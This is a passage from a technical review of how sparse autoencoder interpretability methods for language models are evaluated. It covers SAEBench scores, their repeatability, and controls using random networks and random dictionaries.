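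However, a dictionary can be unstable even when its score is stable. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes over the data, but the directions learned from different random starting points kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a related study with limited computing power, the directions were hardly more alike than random ones when reconstruction already seemed to have stopped improving. Someone who stopped training when the error levelled off could end up with latents that a second run wouldn't find.

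Reconstruction can also rank designs correctly even when its absolute level is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features have more realistic correlations. The similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between each known feature and its closest match in the dictionary, at an L0 of 20.

| Design | Explained variance | Similarity to the true features |
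| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Both columns rank the designs in the same order, so a researcher who picked the design with the highest explained variance would have picked the best one. However, an explained variance of 0.80 would look respectable even though the dictionary mostly fails to match the features.

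The most basic argument for measuring reconstruction is that an SAE can't explain what it leaves out. If 30% of the variance is missing, the latents can't describe whatever the network represents there, however clear each latent is. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction a necessary but not sufficient test. This is right as long as the SAE is allowed enough active latents. In the experiment with 50 artificial features, the true dictionary reconstructed well at the correct L0 and badly below it. So a good dictionary should reach low error at some reasonable L0, but it doesn't have to beat every rival at an L0 chosen in advance. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend spending much less effort on small gains in this trade-off and more on the known faults of SAEs.

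### Counting bits instead of latents

Another proposal keeps reconstruction but changes the measure of simplicity. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey suggested choosing an SAE's size and sparsity using description length, the amount of information needed to write something down. An SAE turns an activation vector into a list of active latents and their strengths, and one can count the bits in that list. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* makes a rough count, with 8 bits for each active latent's strength plus the bits needed to specify which latents are active.

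This treats frequent latents differently from L0, which charges the same for every firing. If a latent fires on a share *p* of inputs, recording whether it is active takes on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. For a dense latent with p = 0.4, this is 0.97 bits, or about 2.4 bits per firing. For a latent with p = 0.001, it is 0.0114 bits, or about 11.4 bits per firing. A dense latent is therefore cheap for the amount it fires, while L0 makes it look like the most expensive kind. Description length also deals with the infinite dictionary that has an L0 of 1. Specifying one latent out of infinitely many could take unlimited bits, and a full count would include the dictionary itself.

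Minimizing description length doesn't automatically prevent absorption. A code that records each latent separately still saves bits when the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short". A code that used the fact that "short" implies "starts with S" would need no bits to record that the "starts with S" latent is active, though it might still need some to record how strongly. This would reduce the incentive to absorb, but only because the code already contained the relationship between the two features.

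Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction, because a shorter description isn't necessarily better if it reconstructs less accurately. Changing L0 in a dictionary of fixed size also changes the reconstruction, so they conclude that description length can't be used to pick L0.

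## SAEBench and the repeatability of its scores

Reconstruction scores don't show whether an SAE's latents match concepts, or whether someone could use them to change what a model does. SAEBench adds tests of both. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. SAEBench's eight kinds of score include loss recovered, absorption and a test of removing biology knowledge from a model. Researchers often use the other five to compare designs. Two later studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), tested how repeatable scores of this kind are.

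### Detection and fuzzing

SAEBench's automated interpretability score uses detection, one of the cheaper methods that replaced simulation. GPT-4o-mini reads sequences that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. In a second call, the model receives the description and 14 unmarked sequences. Two are the sequences that activate the latent most, two come from a sample that favours strong activations, and ten are random. The model predicts which ones activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

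If none of the random sequences activates the latent, a model that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A published SAE that Chanin tested averaged 0.84, or just under 12 correct answers out of 14. The model could reach this average by finding fewer than half of the four activating sequences and making no false predictions, or by finding all four and wrongly picking about two of the random ones. The score is the same in both cases, although the first suggests that the description is too narrow and the second that it is too broad.

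Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The model receives sequences with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the description. Suppose a latent fires on the full stops in legal documents, and its description is "legal text". This description would score high on detection, because the model only has to recognise legal passages, but low on fuzzing, because the description doesn't help the model tell a correctly marked full stop from a wrongly marked noun. *Group-SAE* (2024) notes that testing individual tokens makes fuzzing similar to simulation.

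Detection and fuzzing scores both depend on which examples the describing model is given. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, with higher precision than recall. Its descriptions were based on each latent's strongest examples, which often came from only one or a few languages, so the descriptions missed weaker activations in other languages. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scores improved significantly when the examples came from the latent's whole range of activations.

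### Sparse probing

Sparse probing searches for a known concept among the latents. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a text's language or the profession in a biography. For each text, the procedure averages each latent's activation over the tokens. It then picks the *k* latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues focus on *k* = 1, which tests whether a single latent is enough to detect the concept.

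The rule for picking latents favours strong activations. Suppose one latent is active at strength 1 on 90% of French texts, another is active at strength 20 on 10% of them, and neither is active on other texts. Their average activations on French texts are 0.9 and 2, so the rule picks the second. If half the test texts are French, a classifier using that latent can be right only 55% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. Such cases may be uncommon, since an earlier study found that this rule does about as well as more complex ones.

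### RAVEL

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact in a model while leaving a related fact alone. For example, a researcher might try to make Gemma place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The researcher runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's latent activations over to Paris, and puts the reconstruction back into the model. The model then completes sentences about Paris's country and language.

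The main score is the average of two scores. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The facts are about cities and Nobel Prize winners.

To choose which latents to copy, Karvonen and colleagues train a set of on/off switches, one per latent, on 7,000 examples. The score therefore measures how well the dictionary works when training selects the latents, but doesn't show that a person reading the latents' descriptions would have chosen the same ones. A reference method that could also learn its own directions scored 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for two published SAEs in Chanin's tests.

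### SCR and TPP

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, tests whether a small number of latents contains an unwanted concept. Researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from a model's activations, using biased examples in which, say, all the doctors are men, so the classifier can succeed by detecting gender. They then set the *N* latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced examples. SCR is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and an unbiased one that this closes. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 95%, and the biased one 70% after the latents are set to zero, SCR is (70 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.29.

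Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. Researchers zero out the *N* latents most relevant to one class and measure how much each classifier's accuracy drops. If accuracy drops by 20 percentage points for that class and by an average of 2 for the others, TPP is the difference, 0.18.

Both scores measure how ablating latents affects a separate classifier. The language model doesn't have to run again after the ablation, which makes the tests fast. A high score means that a few latents hold most of the information about a concept and little about other concepts, but it doesn't show that the language model uses those latents.

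### Where the rankings differ

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed Gemma's activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. But at the usual L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

The Matryoshka design gives up some reconstruction accuracy to make its general latents more reliable. Each of its smaller, nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activations on its own. If a small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it needs the general latent to fire on "short", which reduces the benefit of absorption. Karvonen and colleagues think the nested structure also prevents general concepts from splitting into many narrow latents.

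Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. It worsened absorption and, for most designs, SCR, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR. RAVEL and TPP scores were better with an L0 above 400, whereas a low L0 often helped automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

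These results show that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other scores, but they don't show that Matryoshka SAEs describe the model more accurately. Their advantage on SCR didn't appear for Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents professions and gender less clearly. Deciding which scores to trust requires evidence about the scores themselves.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, ran each test five times on the same published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, for example, which texts and latents the test uses. Because the SAE was identical each time, any difference in its score was noise.

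He used the standard deviation *s* of the five results to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each is good evidence of a real difference. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the scores must differ by at least 2.78 × *s*√2 ≈ 3.93*s* to pass a 95% test.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
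| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is the worst of these. With ten latents removed, Chanin's standard setting, its average score was 0.025 and its smallest reliable difference was about 0.04, larger than the score itself. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, had a standard deviation of 0.001 with one latent. Small differences in RAVEL are reliable only for the combined score. RAVEL's cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019.

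### Scores that fall during training

A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and the main RAVEL score improved as training progressed.

TPP fell during training for all four SAEs whenever the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for all four when the test removed 500 latents, and for both BatchTopK SAEs when it removed ten. The steeper of the two BatchTopK declines at ten latents was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over most of the run. Someone relying on that score would conclude that the SAE got worse over most of its training.

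Chanin argues that a score that falls steadily during training must reflect something other than quality. That is a strong assumption, because longer training could in principle improve reconstruction while spreading a concept over more latents, which SCR and TPP are supposed to penalise. The scores might also fall because removing 500 latents destroys information the classifier needs, and does more damage once the latents are well trained. The training curves don't show which explanation is right, so the case against the scores depends partly on his tests with known features.

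### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers often use SAEBench to judge small design changes. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He then separated the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between starting points, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

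Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, meaning that differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variation. Pure noise would exceed that level less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven came from SAEBench's reconstruction tests: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents that ever fire. The others were two settings of the expanded sparse probing test and the main RAVEL score. Squared error and explained variance measure nearly the same thing, so the seven scores provide fewer than seven independent ways to tell these SAEs apart.

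On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant won from each of the three starting points. If the winners were picked at random from the four variants, all three would differ 37.5% of the time (4 × 3 × 2 out of 64), or on about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats these cases as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

He also compared how the scores ranked the SAEs. The average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even within sparse probing, the rankings from one latent and from ten had a correlation of −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, the individual correlations are rough, and low agreement would also be expected if the four similar SAEs were equally good. The low agreement makes a small lead on one score poor evidence for a new design, though it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

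### Tests with known features

To find out whether the scores track quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0, on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and the data had 16,384 features, so he expected each SAE to learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and compared each SAE's scores with how closely its directions matched the true features.

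The table gives the rank correlations. The three columns use 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for the other scores.

| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing did best. Its main weakness is that it stops distinguishing SAEs long before they are perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

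SCR looks reasonable with ten latents, but even then it ranked a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. These results make it harder to argue that the falling SCR scores on Gemma reflect a real decline. The last row of the TPP results was meant as a control, because a good score shouldn't depend on features that the SAE doesn't represent. But the correlations in that row were higher than those for features the SAE could learn.

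The correlations also depend on the quality measure. When Chanin used F1 to measure whether latents fire on the right inputs, TPP's correlations were between −0.49 and −0.69, and sparse probing's fell to between −0.22 and 0.46. He counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure. Sparse probing may track directions more easily than F1 because its classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often barely lowers the score. The results also vary with the artificial data. On three altered versions, the correlation for SCR using ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each figure is based on only five trained SAEs.

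Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way. Automated interpretability requires text that a language model can read and describe, but the artificial features are random directions with no associated text. RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change, but SynthSAEBench produces only activation vectors. So the evidence that these two scores are repeatable doesn't show that they track the true features.

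He did check how they respond to damage by shuffling the directions of the latents in a real SAE for Gemma. Each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
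| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |

The automated interpretability score didn't change, because it depends only on what activates a latent. An SAE can therefore score well on it even if its latents' directions are useless for steering or ablation. The damage did affect the RAVEL and SCR scores, so SCR does measure something, but telling a working SAE from a broken one is much easier than ranking two working ones.

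### Corpus, examples, explainer and wording

Chanin kept SAEBench's procedure fixed, but papers reporting automated interpretability scores often use different procedures. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much these details affect the scores of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. They varied the texts (general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code), the sample of examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of a finished explanation. In a separate comparison, they varied the SAE design.

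They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the explained concept, and the score is high if the texts that activate the latent most are the ones that express the concept. Each experiment covered roughly 160 to 270 latents.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes, and about 0 if a latent's score under one version of the procedure doesn't help predict its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

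| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on scores other than fuzzing. The effect on fuzzing is worrying because the meaning stayed the same. The low repeatability across texts is partly justified, since a latent for programming terms should score worse on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this justification is weaker.

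For all four scores and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than SAE design did. In the full breakdown, design accounted for at most 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, for which the paper gives both 11% and 15%.

The choice of examples especially affected which latents scored best. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten examples at random from each latent's 100 strongest, and repeated this five times. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as little as two random sets of ten would, which with 239 latents is 10 × 10/239 ≈ 0.4 shared latents on average. When only the wording changed, about nine of the top ten stayed the same for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B.

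One latent got nearly identical explanations in all five draws and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The explanation can't account for that range, so van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the texts used for scoring caused it.

#### Single latents and averages

Some of this instability may be specific to the experiment. The average simulation score over all 239 Pythia latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each latent's score had varied independently between draws, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.02. Something must have shifted the scores of many latents together. The paper doesn't identify the cause, so sampling may have a smaller effect in other studies.

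Detection's average was stable, between 0.61 and 0.63, but its intraclass correlation was low. That can happen when latents have similar true scores. If the true scores and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.5. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the error is unchanged, the correlation drops to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.01) ≈ 0.08. A low correlation therefore means that the test can't rank these latents, but not necessarily that its errors are large.

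The two audits are easier to reconcile if we separate single latents from averages. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 is for an average over 1,000 latents. If the latents vary independently, the standard deviation for a single latent is about 0.004 × √1,000 ≈ 0.13. An average can therefore be precise enough to compare two SAEs even if the list of top latents is unreliable. But the comparison works only if both SAEs go through the same procedure. A different corpus or explaining model can shift every latent's score in the same direction, and averaging over more latents doesn't remove that shift. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explaining model and a measure of stability.

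### Ten active examples and ten silent ones

Another experiment raises the separate question of whether detection favours sparse units by construction. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from the examples that activated them most strongly, then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Ten of the 20 did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

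| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse, 8 of 8,192 neurons active | 0.866 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Dense, similar loss | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 |

The equally wide dense model is the most useful comparison because it rules out width as the explanation. Sparsity raised the score, but it is less clear whether it made the neurons easier to understand to the same degree.

Because the score uses equal numbers of active and silent examples, it is a form of balanced accuracy and penalizes broad explanations only lightly, especially for units that rarely activate. The table shows the score an explanation would get if it covered every example that activates the unit, plus others that don't, and the model followed it exactly.

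| Neuron | Explanation covers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active on 20% of examples | Twice too many | 0.875 |
| Active on 0.1% of examples | Twice too many | 0.9995 |
| Active on 0.1% of examples | 20 times too many | 0.99 |

The average neuron in the sparse model is active on 8/8,192, or about 0.1%, of tokens. It is active in a larger share of passages, since a passage needs only one active token to count. The test therefore hardly penalises broad explanations of the model's rarer neurons, while it can penalise similar explanations of neurons that fire often. How much this leniency contributed to the gap between 0.667 and 0.866 depends on which mistakes GPT-4o-mini made, and the overall score doesn't separate mistakes on silent examples from those on active ones. Leniency could explain the whole gap if nearly all the mistakes on the wide dense model were on silent examples, but not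 if only half were, because removing that half would raise the model's score only to 0.833.

Other evidence suggests that at least part of the gap is real. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen sparse neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They don't report doing the same for dense neurons. The dense models' scores could also partly reflect explanations that fail on the active examples, since rare activation doesn't prevent that kind of failure.

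SAEBench's test is lenient in the same way, because ten of its 14 sequences are random. At a fixed L0 of 100, the average latent fires on 2.4% of tokens in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and on 0.15% in one of 65,536. Some of the rise in automated interpretability with dictionary size could therefore come from the test being easier for rarer latents. Comparing units with similar firing frequencies, or reporting accuracy separately for active and inactive examples, would show how much of the rise this explains.

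## Random networks and random dictionaries that score well

Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE's latents to see which scores would fall. Two other groups replaced whole parts of the network or the dictionary with random numbers. A score that measures what a network learned should fall when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier applied this reasoning to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer.

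A score that doesn't fall when a random network replaces the trained one may still measure something real, but it is no longer evidence of learning. Suppose 90% of latents from a trained network score above 0.8, and so do 85% of latents from a random one. If a latent is equally likely to come from either network, learning that it scored above 0.8 raises the probability that it came from the trained one only from 50% to 51%. If just 10% of the random network's latents scored that high, the probability would rise to 90%.

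### Pythia with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, later revised as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026). They took Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

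| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random weights | Random | Trained |
| All random | Random | Random |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token appears |

For the second and third versions, they drew the weights in each matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, so the weights kept their overall size. In the noise control, the word "the" gets a different vector at each occurrence. The activations then have no consistent relationship to the text, and any explanation should do no better than chance.

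The TopK SAEs had 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents in total as the residual stream has dimensions. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents and then, in the fuzzing test, used the explanations to judge whether the right tokens were marked. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

### Scores from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

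In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 410 million parameters the curves for trained and random models already looked alike. For the largest model, a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes gives these fuzzing scores:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Random weights | 0.87 |
| All random | 0.87 |
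| Untrained | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.50 |

These figures are second-hand, but the individual latents that Heap and colleagues published are broadly consistent with them. Sixteen randomly chosen latents from the trained model average 0.85, and the first five listed for the noise control average 0.51. Sixteen latents are too few to confirm that the random models did better than the trained one, but they fit the main finding that the trained model had no clear lead.

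Explained variance, which measures reconstruction, was also broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the noise control. The two random versions with matched weight sizes were closer to the trained model than the untrained version was, so reconstruction measures seem to depend partly on the scale of the weights. Loss recovered is not useful here because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

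Dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain why the gap closed. Larger models did have larger dictionaries, from about 33,000 latents to about 262,000, and only the larger dictionaries could give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary its own latent. But when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary for the 160-million-parameter model from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, the versions stayed in the same order.

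In another check, they kept the trained model but made the SAE worse. On Pythia-1B, they trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and only four latents active at a time. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly lower than for the standard SAEs, but the interpretability scores were about the same. Reconstruction metrics could therefore distinguish these worse SAEs from the standard ones, although they had failed to separate trained from random networks.

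### Latents tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler, and found a measure that separated them. For each latent, they took the examples that activate it most and worked out what share of its total activation fell on each distinct token. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

where qᵢ is the share that falls on token *i*. If a latent fires only on "tasks", one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. (The published values appear to use a scale that runs from 0 to 1.)

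In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. Among the 16 published latents from Pythia-6.9B, the eight from the earlier layers have an average entropy of 0.14, and the eight from the later layers average 0.52. In the random models, entropy tended to stay low at every depth, and in the noise control it was always high.

Each of nine latents from random versions of Pythia-6.9B fires on a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "Fest", in its three strongest published examples. One latent from layer 20 fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation for it was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only that explanation would think the random network had a concept of authority.

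A latent from layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy is 0.64 and its fuzzing score is 0.90. Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a high score only in the trained model. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation scored.

Single-token latents are also the easiest kind to explain, which could account for random models scoring as well as trained ones or better. A latent from layer 28 of the trained model scored only 0.71 because Llama's explanation, about "fragments of words", missed that all five of the latent's published examples mention Procter & Gamble. A person would probably have named the company.

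Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, since the noise control has high entropy even though its latents mean nothing. It can also be misleading for individual latents. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on the context. A latent for a single word could have a higher entropy just because the word appears as several tokens, with and without a capital letter. The calculation also leaves out whatever activates a latent weakly, because it uses only the strongest examples. Heap and colleagues describe the measure as preliminary, and not as a direct measure of how abstract a latent is.

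### Structure that comes from the text

These results could mean that the interpretability score is flawed, or that it correctly detects sparse structure that was already in the text. Each position holds exactly one of 50,000 tokens, so token identity is about as sparse as a feature can be. A random network still gives each token a fixed vector, and its layers add to the residual stream without erasing what is there, so an SAE can find the token's vector in the sum.

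Heap and colleagues used a toy model to show how such structure can survive random weights. Suppose an activation vector is

x = Dz + noise

where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The list z hasn't changed. The same few features are active at the same strengths, and only their directions are different.

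Real networks also contain nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested a random two-layer network. They generated inputs of 256 numbers from 512 artificial features, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs could reconstruct the structured inputs with much sparser activations than the noise. After both had passed through the random network, the difference was much smaller, and the outputs were fairly sparse for both kinds of input. Word vectors and matched noise also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. Random networks may therefore create sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

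The noise control gives some reason to think that preservation matters more than created sparsity for the interpretability scores. Created sparsity could make activations easier to reconstruct, but an explanation of a latent can succeed only if the latent's firing depends on the text. When Heap and colleagues broke the link between tokens and vectors, the scores dropped to chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the noise control has trained weights, unlike the untrained models.

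If this is right, the score correctly measures how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires. A latent for "papers" does fire on "papers", and a good explanation predicts that. But it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence that the network learned the concept. A trained model has token latents too, and its high average score could come largely from them.

### One-layer transformers and chess

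Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer language model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than token frequencies alone would provide. Heap and colleagues' results for the smallest Pythia model are consistent with this, so the studies disagree mainly about larger models.

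The other study, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues in 2024, used models trained on board games. SAEs for the trained chess model did much better than SAEs for a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure of language already corresponds to concepts people recognise, while the structure of chess transcripts may not.

A typical concept for a chess model is "there is a knight on F3". No single token in a list of moves contains this information, because the knight may have arrived ten moves ago and the opponent may have captured it since. A network has to combine the moves to work it out. A random network has not been trained to do this, but it can pass on the word "papers" without training. The random control is therefore most informative for concepts that a network has to compute, and a random language model would have less opportunity to score well on a test built from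 them.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A second control keeps the trained network and makes part of the dictionary random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions stay fixed at their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

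The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing tests whether one or five latents can detect a concept. Causal editing (RAVEL) tests whether an edit can change one fact while preserving others.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
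| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that the restricted versions match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). The restricted versions' scores don't all come from the same dictionary, because the 0.69 is from the fully frozen decoder and the 0.73 is from the soft-frozen one. The abstract doesn't identify which version scored 0.87, but the paper elsewhere gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. No single version matched the trained SAE on every measure, since the fully frozen decoder did badly at causal editing and the soft-frozen one lost 0.13 on sparse probing with five latents.

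#### What each version leaves to training

Interpretability and sparse probing scores hardly changed when Chanin shuffled the latents' directions, because they depend only on the encoder. Training can still improve the encoder when the decoder is frozen, so a good score from a frozen decoder shows that the encoder can learn useful latents despite random directions, but not that random latents are interpretable.

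The frozen encoder is the better control for these scores, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its sparse-probing accuracy was still well above chance, at 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues think dictionary size alone can inflate sparse-probing accuracy, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by accident, and the test selects those few.

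#### A floor of about 0.5 for causal editing

The causal editing scores need a different correction, because an edit that did nothing would get 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, for an average of 0.5. Relative to that baseline, the trained SAE's 0.72 is a gain of 0.22. The soft-frozen decoder keeps all of that gain, while the fully frozen decoder's 0.55 is a gain of only 0.05.

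On other layers, because of this floor, the comparison shows little about whether random directions are as good as learned ones. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the restricted versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU dictionary failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a sparse probing score of exactly 0.50. It still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Since a broken dictionary came that close, the trained SAE could barely edit facts in that layer either.

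### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

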